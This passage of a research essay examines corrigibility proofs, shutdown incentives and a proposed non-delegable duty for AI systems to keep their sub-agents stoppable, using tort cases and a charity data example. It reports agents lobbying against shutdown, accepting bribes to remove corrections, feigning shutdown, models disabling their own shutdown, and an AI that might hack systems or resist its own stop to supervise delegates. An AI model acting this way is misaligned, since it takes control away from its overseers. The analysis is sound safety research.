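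Carey invented the error rate and the payoffs, so the game can't be used to estimate how often real systems would behave this way, but it does refute the idea that uncertainty alone is enough. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere. The system should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. It would then have a duty of result for its own shutdown, but no duty of any kind for its sub-agents unless they had to carry the module too.

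### Holtman's correction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020, revised from a 2019 paper) claims to satisfy all five conditions. Its main example is an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until people press a button to end petrol production, and subtracts 2 afterwards. Each electric car always adds 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. Without a correction, the agent builds nine cars instead of ten in some steps and uses the spare capacity to lobby for a delay.

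Holtman adds a correction to the agent's reward when the button is pressed. The correction equals the future reward the agent would have expected under its normal reward function, minus the future reward it expects under the function that applies after the press. With this correction, the agent in the simulations stopped lobbying, even when lobbying would have been very effective, and switched to electric cars on time.

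This is close to the indifference that failed in 2015, but Holtman changes the model of the agent. Soares and colleagues had put the utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it, while Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, so the agent can modify it or build a successor with a different one. The agent judges all possible futures by its current reward function. A successor with different goals would act in ways that score worse by that function, so the agent has a reason not to build it.

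Holtman calls this incentive emergent because nobody has to write a rule about successors. The incentive also protects the reward function that applies after the button press, as long as there is some chance of a press. Holtman admits that this part is hard to explain informally, so he relies on a proof.

In one simulation, the agent could change the normal reward for electric cars. The agent was indifferent to raising the reward from 1 to 1.5, because petrol cars would still earn a higher reward and its successor would behave the same way. It avoided raising the reward to 2 or more, because the successor might then build electric cars too early.

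The completed design has a second correction term, and Holtman's proof covers a large set of "non-hostile" universes. One requirement is that pressing or disabling the button must involve some loss for the agent. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone if interfering with it reduced that step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if production rose by 1%. This is much like the weakness Carey found. Holtman thinks engineers can usually ensure that tampering with the button involves a loss.

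The agent's incentive to keep the correction must also be too strong for anyone to outbid. Holtman imagined a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it held out until the offer reached 5,006 cars. A larger penalty would make the agent harder to bribe, but it might then devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function.

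Holtman's agent therefore has something like a duty of own care. It takes precautions when it calculates that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and a strong enough force or a large enough bribe can defeat them. The simulated agent also predicts its world perfectly, which no real system does, though Holtman expects the design to help some agents that learn. Meeting the five conditions may not be enough, since Holtman's later work describes an agent that provably meets them and is still less corrigible than one would like.

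### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment if the agent can rewire itself to receive a higher reward. The proof assumes that the agent counts the rewired rewards as real ones. Holtman's agent would not, because it judges the rewiring by its current reward function. Nayebi's solution is to give the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

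1. Deference: the agent proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it.
2. Switch access: it does not change the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells the human is true.
4. Caution: it avoids steps that alter what it or others could do later.
5. Usefulness: it does its task well.

The agent's total score is the weighted sum of its scores on the five objectives, with the weights spaced so that lower objectives can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that waits for approval scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, takes no care and does its task as badly as possible. An agent that acts without approval loses 7 and can gain at most 4 + 1, so it scores at most −2, which is always worse than waiting.

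Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the agent's best policy is always to wait for the human's approval, leave the off switch alone, tell the truth and take the most cautious option. This holds even if the human is badly informed or irrational, but the agent will still carry out harmful actions if the human approves everything. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi has to assume that the human refuses permission whenever shutting the agent down would be better.

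The fourth of the 2015 conditions does not arise in a single-round game, so Nayebi extends the game to many rounds and lets the agent create sub-agents. An agent now counts as corrigible only if every sub-agent it creates shuts down on request, leaves the switch alone and creates only sub-agents that do the same. This definition imposes a duty of result that covers the whole chain of sub-agents.

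But the theorem does not show that an agent would choose to create such sub-agents. Nayebi defines creating a sub-agent so that the new agent inherits the same five objectives. Designers could build a system this way, which is probably better than hoping the right incentive emerges. But the theorem therefore assumes a solution to the part of the problem that the indifferent agent failed to solve.

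### What the error bound promises

Real systems would have to learn the five objectives from data, and would do so imperfectly, so Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent fails. For a single round, the bound is the total error multiplied by a constant that depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so a total error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 2.3%.

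Over T rounds the bound is also multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

where γ, the discount factor, says how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. For γ = 1/3 and ten rounds this comes to 29,524. If the other terms would limit failure to one in a million in a single round, the limit is about 3% over ten rounds. By fourteen rounds it exceeds 100% and promises nothing.

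The discount factor, γ, is a separate problem, because adjusting the weights can satisfy the theorem's conditions only if γ is below 1/3 at best. Otherwise, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. The true limit seems to be about 1/11, because raising the fourth weight, as the proof requires, means raising the three above it as well. An agent that values the next round at less than a tenth of the present one would be bad at planning ahead. In the abstract, Nayebi also refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. Ordinary testing can estimate an average, but it may miss a rare situation where the agent has learned deference badly.

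The bound also counts only the agent's own failures: acting without approval, switching itself off unasked, lying or taking an incautious step. It does not count a sub-agent ignoring a stop request. So although Nayebi's definition sets a duty of result, the guarantee covers only the agent's own conduct, as a duty of own care would.

Neither Nayebi nor the earlier researchers derive a duty to ensure that care is taken. In their models, a delegate either stops or does not, and there is no standard of reasonable care for it to meet.

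Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has altered, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any program, one can build an agent that breaks the rules if and only if that program finishes running, so a test that worked on every agent would also tell us whether any program will finish, which no general method can do. A system that delegates to strangers' agents therefore can't rely on a universal test. It can still check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, and the result doesn't rule out proofs about particular simple programs, such as Carey's module.

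A delegate that passes its tests may meet a slightly different situation in use. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) proved that if all agents that are nearly optimal at a known goal shut down within N steps on average in one setting, they do so within N + 1 in a sufficiently similar setting. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Gunter and colleagues would let designers count a shutdown as safe only if the agent has left no remote sub-agents behind, but warn that this may be hard to measure.

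In 2025 Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to measure each objective in current language models. In the more modest version published in February 2026, Nayebi says the results are not a "turn-key solution" for such models and presents them as a guide to what developers should try to estimate.

### A thousand delegates

Even if each sub-agent is very reliable, a large number of them may not be. Suppose an agent has n delegates, and each independently ignores a stop request with probability p. All of them stop with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one keeps running with probability

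1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.001, the chance that at least one delegate keeps running is about 1% with ten delegates, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. To keep that chance at 1% with a thousand delegates, we would need each one to fail only about once in 100,000 requests. The models that protected their peers in experiments misbehaved far more often than once in a thousand trials, though the peers were not their sub-agents.

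The formula gives the chance of at least one failure, but the damage depends on how the delegates are arranged. If the first agent sends the request directly to all thousand, on average one of them keeps running. If they instead form a single line, in which each delegate passes the request to the next, the chance of at least one failure is still 63%. But a delegate that ignores the request doesn't pass it on, so every delegate below it also keeps running, and on average about 368 would not stop. A designer can avoid most of this damage by giving the human a direct channel to every sub-agent, or by giving each one a timer.

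These figures assume that the delegates fail independently, which is unlikely if they are copies of one model. Suppose a thousand copies share a flaw that makes them all ignore one stop request in a thousand, and they all obey the rest. Each copy still fails with probability 0.001, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 63% to 0.1%. However, whenever one copy fails, all thousand keep running. If failures were independent, the chance that all thousand would fail together would be 1 in 10^3000.

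Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. For example, one request in a hundred might arrive in an unusual form, such as a tool's output, and each copy might then have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring it. The average failure rate is again 0.001, but at least one copy keeps running about 1% of the time, and when that happens about a hundred usually do. A designer who knows only that p is 0.001 can conclude only that the chance of at least one failure among a thousand delegates is between 0.1% and 100%.

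Sub-agents that inherit their creator's objectives, as in Nayebi's design, also inherit any mistake in how the creator learned them, such as a sign error like Carey's. These shared flaws weaken backups. Two stop mechanisms that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail only once in a million if their failures are independent, but if the same bug disables both, the second adds no protection. Shared flaws also make testing less informative, because a thousand identical copies that all obey in the same test provide little more evidence than one.

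## What a non-delegable duty to preserve shutdownability would demand

Even a very reliable sub-agent sometimes ignores a stop request, so an AI system that uses many of them should expect that one will eventually keep running. Employers, schools and drivers also rely on people who sometimes fail, and courts have had to decide when the employer, school or driver is liable for those failures. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the same question for an AI assistant.

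| | Who is responsible | What triggers it | Must the delegate be at fault? | Does a deliberate act end it? | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bushey* (vicarious) | Employer | Employment, and harm characteristic of the employer's activity | Yes | No | Harm from the employee's private life |
| *Morrison* (vicarious) | Employer | Employment, and a wrong closely connected with the job | Yes | Only if the employee is pursuing his own ends | Wrongs for which the job merely gave the opportunity |
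| *Woodland* | School | Taking charge of a vulnerable person and passing that charge to someone else | Yes | The court did not have to decide | Services the school only arranges |
| *Maloney* | Car owner | Using equipment that is dangerous if badly maintained | Yes | The court did not have to decide | Faults that careful work would not have prevented |
| *AA* | Diocese | Giving a priest a role that brings children into his care | Yes, by carelessness or on purpose | No | Children in his care for private reasons |
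| Model Spec clause | AI assistant | Delegating work | Apparently not | The clause makes no exception | Systems to which the assistant has delegated nothing |

In *Woodland*, *Maloney* and *AA*, the defendant could delegate the work and chose how to arrange it. The victim had no say in the arrangement and no practical way to check it, so the defendant could not escape liability by showing it had chosen its delegate carefully. People who use AI systems are in much the same position as Annie Woodland's parents. They don't pick the sub-agents, may not know how many there are, and could not inspect them.

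*Maloney* is the closest of these cases to shutdown because it concerned brakes, which, like an off switch, stop something before it does harm. Brakes protect strangers as well as the owner, and a fault in them may go unnoticed until someone needs them. *Woodland* shows that a duty can cover the conduct of people the delegator never engaged, and *AA* shows that it can cover a delegate's deliberate wrong.

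The law and OpenAI's Model Spec differ over what starts the duty. A driver must keep her brakes working whether or not she hires a mechanic, but OpenAI's clause applies only once the assistant has delegated work, so it may not cover a successor. A duty modelled on *Maloney* would cover the successor, because it would begin whenever an AI system sets up something that can keep acting without it. All five courts also required somebody to have been at fault, whereas OpenAI's clause, on its most natural reading, does not.

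Nobody appears to have proposed, in those words, that an AI system's duty to preserve shutdownability should be non-delegable. The proposal has to rest on an analogy with these cases, and the analogy could fail even if the courts decided them all correctly.

### A research task that does not stop

Suppose a health charity asks an AI system to find out whether a common sleeping pill makes old people more likely to fall. The system starts three sub-agents. One collects published trials, another extracts the figures, and the third builds a statistical model from patient records. The modelling sub-agent needs more computing power, so it hires an outside service. The service launches a copy of its own agent on another company's machines, to run for three weeks. On the fourth day the charity's research director learns that some of the patients never agreed to this use of their records, and she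 orders a stop. The AI system and its three sub-agents stop within a minute, but the copy keeps reading the records.

Each grade of duty asks for something different at each stage:

| | Before delegation | During the work | At the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of own care | Choose suitable sub-agents and tell them how to stop | Check on them sensibly and act on warning signs | Pass on the request and stop |
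| Duty that care be taken | The same, and everyone further down must choose and instruct carefully too | Everyone in the chain supervises their own delegates carefully | Everyone who receives the request acts on it carefully |
| Duty of result | Start nothing unless it, and whatever it starts, will stop | Keep every delegate stoppable, including new ones | Every delegate stops, including the copy |

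Whether the AI system broke its duty depends on why the copy kept running. The service may have carelessly left the copy off its shutdown list. In that case, if the AI system chose its sub-agents sensibly and warned them about hiring others, it kept a duty of own care but broke a duty that care be taken. The same is true if the service ignored the request so that it could bill for the full three weeks, because on the reasoning in *AA* a deliberate wrong is still a failure of care. If a flood cut the cable to the machines and nobody was careless, the AI system broke only a duty of result.

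The duty to see that care is taken is harder to apply to the modelling sub-agent than to the service it hired, because the service is a company, which a court can find careless, while the sub-agent is software. Someone would have to decide what a reasonably careful sub-agent would have asked before hiring the service, and English lawyers have not settled the similar question about a hospital's diagnostic tool.

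Once the director gives her order, the AI system can do very little under any of the three grades, because it has to stop too. It can send a message and report what it knows, but it can no longer look for a better service or negotiate a right to switch off the copy. Whether the copy stops depends mostly on what happened when the modelling sub-agent hired the service days earlier.

Legal responsibility also becomes hard to trace at that point. Srinivasan (2026) points out that when agents delegate across different providers, the chain of authorisation breaks, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know which others it invoked. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that "the AI did it", but does not specify which of several companies this applies to. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think that a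 person who chooses an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing others, they consider negligent supervision the more likely claim, but the charity's director could hardly have supervised a copy she had never heard of.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind try to keep responsibility from disappearing in such chains. Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, which passes part of it to C. A has no contract with C, so if C fails, A holds B liable and B seeks recourse from C. Each agent is accountable for everything it has taken on, even when a subcontractor is at fault. When B delivers its work, it also supplies signed confirmations of C's part. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's.

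This is close to a non-delegable duty, although Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with whether a task gets done properly, not whether it stops. They accept that users can't be expected to audit a sub-agent many steps down the chain, so they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human for fresh authority. Only asking the human helps with shutdown, because even if the modelling sub-agent had agreed to pay for any harm the service did, the copy would still be reading the records.

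### Five candidate clauses

The example suggests rules that designers could write into an AI system's instructions or train it to follow. The rules draw on the cases and existing proposals about delegation, but their combination is an inference, and no developer is known to have tested it.

1. Do not start, build or hire another system unless humans have a tested way to stop it that does not depend on you.
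2. Require every delegate to follow these same clauses, and do not use one that won't.
3. Keep a record of all delegates that authorised humans can read without your help.
4. When you receive a stop request, pass it to your delegates at once, then stop.
5. Report any delegate that has not confirmed that it has stopped.

The clause about tested stops matters most, because the AI system applies it while it still has a choice. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar rule for results, under which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome. If no one can, the agent should divide the task into smaller parts until someone can verify them. The same rule for stopping would have required the modelling sub-agent to ask for a trial in which the service started a copy, the charity ordered it to stop, and both confirmed that it had.

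It would be sensible to test the stop in several wordings, and late in a long job as well as at the start. Gabison and Xian note that agents built on language models may respond differently when the same request is reworded, and that their limited memory restricts how long a sequence of actions they can manage. A stop mechanism outside the agent avoids much of this difficulty. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that Nvidia announced in September 2026, which confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine it if it tries to leave.

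The clause probably should not have an exception for emergencies. As Noam Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents*, a human agent may appoint a subagent without permission if something unforeseen happens, she cannot reach her principal, and she has to act to protect the principal's interests. But if an AI system cannot reach its user when it delegates, the user may not be able to reach the delegate either.

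Passing the stop clauses down the chain extends the duty to the copy. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to shrink at each step, so that a sub-agent receives only the access its part of the work requires. The stop clauses, however, should apply in full at every step. If the sub-agent had to obey them but could hire a service that didn't have to, the director would be no better off.

The AI system cannot watch every link itself. It could rely on signed reports in which the sub-agent vouches for the service and the service vouches for the copy, with an outside body certifying that each checks its own delegates properly. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, so for dangerous work the director should have a direct channel to the copy.

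With a record, she would at least have known that the copy existed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) represents delegation as a graph in which users, agents, sub-agents and tools are points, and each act of delegation is a line between two of them. The user's mandate and the graph determine what an agent may do, independently of the agent's own policy, so checking its actions against them can reveal mistakes that the agent cannot detect. For the same reason, the record of delegates should be kept where the AI system cannot change it unnoticed.

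Businesses may object to this because, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. As a compromise, the service could leave the information with a trusted third party, which would open it when someone orders a stop.

The clause on relaying requests needs a time limit, such as ten seconds to send the messages, because an AI system allowed to wait for every reply would have an excuse to keep running. In Nayebi's multi-round model, designers can penalise late shutdown, which would discourage delay. The stop request could also cancel the delegates' credentials automatically. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cancelling credentials all the way down a chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. This might not have stopped the copy, but it could have cut off the copy's access to the patient records, which was the director's main concern.

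Under the last clause, the AI system would report that its three sub-agents had stopped and that the service had not replied. Silence should count as a failure to stop. The AI system has to send this report before it stops, so another program or a person must collect any late replies.

These clauses do not fit neatly into one of the three grades. The requirement of a tested stop is a duty of result, but the AI system can always meet it by refusing to delegate. The AI system does the relaying and reporting itself. If it follows every clause and the copy still keeps running, its developers should count this as a failure of the AI system, just as Essex had to answer for a teacher it had never engaged. Otherwise they might accept that it chose its delegates sensibly and investigate no further. But being responsible for the failure should not give the AI system any additional powers to put things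 right.

### Damages, policing and self-preservation

Tort law mostly operates after harm has occurred. Annie Woodland's claim took years, but the prospect of such claims is supposed to make other schools more careful. But an AI system has no money to lose, and *AI agent agency* warns that liability cannot discipline models directly, because they behave very differently from people and can be disloyal in unexpected ways. Damages also cannot make the patients' records private again, so an AI system needs a rule that applies before it delegates.

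*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) treats AI agents as actors that bear legal duties and looks to design to achieve the law's aims. This suggests that designers can use tort law's account of who has failed without using its remedy. A duty to keep delegates stoppable can guide an AI system that will never face a lawsuit, if its developers train it to comply and test whether it does. The borrowing is still only partial, because AA had a financial reason to pursue the Diocese through three courts, and there may be nobody with a similar reason to investigate an AI system that lost track of a sub-agent but caused no obvious harm.

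A more serious worry is that an AI system could take the duty of result too literally. If its goal is that no delegate keeps running after a stop request, it has a reason to break into the service's computers and switch off the copy. It might also monitor other companies' agents in case its delegates ever hire them.

OpenAI's Model Spec helps prevent this. It forbids a model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and gives vigilantism as an example. But the model may consider such aims if they are strictly instrumental to following its instructions, and one of those instructions is to ensure that sub-agents stop. A model could conclude that breaking into the service was the only way to comply. The Model Spec also requires the model to do nothing when two of its highest-level rules conflict. That would probably rule out the break-in, but it would be better not to rely on the model noticing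 the conflict.

The duty would be safer if it limited what the AI system may start and listed what the system may do when a stop fails. The system could repeat the request, cancel credentials that it issued, and report to a human. It would have no authority over agents that it had not started or hired, directly or through others, much as a school is not responsible for the zoo keeper. The drawback is that an AI system that knows the copy is still running and how to break in and stop it must leave it alone until a human acts.

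The duty could also give the AI system a reason to resist its own shutdown. If it must supervise its sub-agents and someone orders it, but not them, to stop, it can argue that stopping would leave them unsupervised. There is some reason to take this seriously. Potter and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown far more often when it knew of another AI system, even though it had no duty to look after that system.

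The AI system's own shutdown must therefore take priority over all its duties regarding its delegates. Once it has sent its messages, or its ten seconds have run out, its duty to supervise ends, and the people who hold the record take over. Designers could make this easier by giving every delegate a permission that expires each hour unless a human, or a separate program under human control, renews it. The AI system would then not have to keep running to make sure its delegates stop. Expiring permissions would sometimes waste good work. A failure in the renewal program could end a three-week calculation on its twentieth day, so designers would also have to make sure that delegates saved their progress.

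### The safety tax

Thorstad uses "safety tax" to mean performance sacrificed to make an AI system safer. He accepts that some safety taxes are justified, but worries that an exaggerated view of shutdown resistance leads researchers to impose unnecessary ones.

His example is a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The method aims to give agents preferences only between outcomes that last equally long, because an agent with no preference about how long it runs has nothing to gain from avoiding shutdown. The researchers trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button prolonged the game. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and on usefulness, which is the coins it collects as a share of the most it could expect to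 collect in a game of the same length.

In Thorstad's version, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A fully neutral agent chooses the longer game half the time, however many coins it offers. Suppose the best route collects one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100 coins, while the neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, and this gap grows as the long game offers more coins. Both agents get a perfect usefulness score, because each collects as many coins as it can in the time it has.

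Thorstad does not apply this to delegation, and explicitly sets aside the problem of keeping a system possible to shut down as it changes. But a duty to use only stoppable delegates would also make a system less useful. The charity's AI system might have to reject the fastest service, or the only one that could do the calculation.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often people need to stop something. Suppose a service without a reliable stop charges £100 a job and one with a tested stop charges £120. Over 1,000 jobs, the safer service costs £20,000 more. If five of those jobs need stopping, and each failure to stop does £5,000 of damage, the safer service prevents £25,000 of damage and is worth the extra cost. If only two need stopping, it prevents £10,000 of damage and is not worth the extra cost in purely financial terms.

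This calculation assumes that whoever pays the £20 also suffers the damage. In the example, the charity saves the money and the patients lose their privacy, so the charity has a reason to choose the cheaper service even when the safer one is worth having. On Traynor's reasoning about drivers, the cost of a reliable stop should count as part of the cost of delegating. Competition makes people less likely to accept that cost voluntarily. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to skip expensive checks to undercut their rivals, and they propose mandatory minimum checks for certain kinds of task. They also worry that poorer users will be unable to afford safety.

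Some tasks could be exempt from this overhead. Tomašev and colleagues would let short, simple, low-stakes tasks bypass their more elaborate procedures. A sub-agent that looks up one article and finishes in two seconds hardly needs a tested stop, because it will finish before anyone can order it to stop. The exemption should apply only if the sub-agent cannot start others, since a chain of two-second agents, each starting the next, could run for as long as the copy.

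A mathematical result offers some hope of avoiding this loss of performance elsewhere. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of modifying an agent's goal so that it accepts corrections and creates only agents that also do both. The method lets the agent reject updates to itself and its descendants, which removes its reason to avoid creating correctable ones. It also penalises creating any other kind of agent. The modified agent is supposed to perform as well as before whenever nobody asks for an update.

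The proof concerns a simplified model in which the actions that create uncorrectable agents are known. The charity would be paying in large part to find out whether using an outside service is one of those actions. The result does not obviously help when the stoppable delegate is only slower or more expensive, like the construction machinery with a stop function.

### Whether people would stop watching

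If an AI system has a duty to keep its delegates stoppable, the people who run it may decide that they no longer need to ensure this themselves. The research director might never look at the record of delegates because she assumes the AI system would tell her about any problem.

Tort law does not support that attitude. A non-delegable duty makes another party liable for the harm without releasing anyone else. Essex was liable for what happened in the swimming pool, but the teacher and the lifeguard were still negligent. An AI system's "duty" to keep its delegates stoppable is only a specification for its behaviour, and all the legal duties remain with people and companies. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible company director could not authorise an AI agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. Agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so harm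 of this kind is foreseeable.

But the legal position alone will not keep people attentive. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people come to accept a system's suggestions without scrutiny, and that frequent requests for approval make this worse. OpenAI has the same concern about asking users to confirm trivial steps. The reporting clause should therefore require a message only when a stop has failed or a delegate no longer has a tested stop, not each time a sub-agent starts.

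The opposite danger is that an organisation may put a person into a chain of delegation to absorb the blame, without giving her real control. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A director who receives a list of 400 unconfirmed delegates and has one minute to act would be in that position. She needs a single command that reaches them all, and some practice in using it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an AI system could do, so that they keep their skills. Regular rehearsals of a full stop would likewise keep the director in practice, and would also test whether the delegates stop.

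### Two simpler rules

Designers could instead limit only the AI system's own acts by telling it never to interfere when humans try to stop an AI system. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is close to this. Such a rule is easy to state and gives the AI system no reason to police anyone or to stay running as a supervisor. If every agent followed it perfectly, a duty about delegates would be almost unnecessary, because the copy would have stopped when the director's request reached it.

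But the request might never reach it, and not every agent will follow the rule. In the example, the AI system interfered with nothing and the copy still ran. A defender of the bare limit could sensibly extend it to forbid starting a system that one has good reason to think nobody can stop. That would bring the rule quite close to the clause requiring a tested stop, but the two would still differ when the AI system doesn't know whether a service can be stopped. Under the extended limit it may go ahead, whereas under the clause it must find out first. This difference would matter in practice, because an AI system will often know little about an outside service.

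The other simple rule is vicarious liability, under which the AI system is liable for whatever its sub-agents do. Developers could apply it by training all the agents together and penalizing the first agent for any misconduct by those below it. They would not have to define a special duty about shutdown, and the rule would also cover theft, lies and careless statistics. This may well be the better approach for a company that builds and controls every agent in the chain.

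Vicarious liability works less well at the boundary with the outside service, where the example went wrong. A principal usually isn't vicariously liable for an independent contractor, and the service is one. Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control to be vicariously liable, but the charity's AI system had no control over the service.

The rule must also define what counts as a wrong. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an AI agent can truly commit a tort only if it has a legal duty to break. For shutdown, this means the AI system could be held responsible for the copy's failure to stop only if the copy itself had a duty to stop. The clause that passes the duty down the chain would give it that duty. Designers could drop these conditions and hold the AI system responsible for everything that happens below it, but that would include the flood that cut the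 cable, and the system might learn to avoid delegating or to hide its delegates.

### When a human removes the off switch

The proposal is least certain when a person deliberately gives up the ability to stop an AI system. Suppose that, before the trouble over the records, the charity's director tires of false alarms that interrupt the calculation. She understands the risk and tells the AI system to disable the service's stop mechanism.

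Hart and Honoré would normally attribute the consequences of her free and informed choice to her. *Reeves* is an exception because the police had a duty to guard against a prisoner on suicide watch choosing to kill himself. The question is whether an AI system should have a similar duty to guard against humans choosing to give up control. A duty to preserve people's power over AI systems looks odd if it overrides what they decide to do with that power.

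*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. According to the paper, no one yet knows how to design agents that defer to legitimate authority without becoming tools for misuse. The distinction helps if an intruder orders the AI system to disable the stop. The director does have authority to run a research project, but that may not include authority to give up a safeguard that protects other people. A car owner can't waive the need for brakes on behalf of the driver in front. The patients, the company whose machines the copy uses and the developer of the AI system may all have an interest in the stop.

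An AI system with the proposed duty should therefore probably refuse to disable the mechanism itself, unless somebody with authority over the safeguard has approved. It should explain what the director would lose and offer to reduce the false alarms. If she then decides to disable the mechanism by hand, the AI system should not physically stop her or secretly restore it, because an AI system that overrules people whenever it thinks they have too little control over AI is difficult to control. The original account of corrigibility, as Thorstad summarises it, includes a tendency to repair safety measures that break, but this mechanism did not break.

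The AI system can decline to send new work to the service, because nobody now has a tested way to stop it, and can report the change to whoever else has authority over the project. For the copy that is already running, the AI system could ask the director either to let it finish or to shut it down while the mechanism still works. If she refuses, none of the cases establishes whether she alone would be responsible if the copy later failed to stop.
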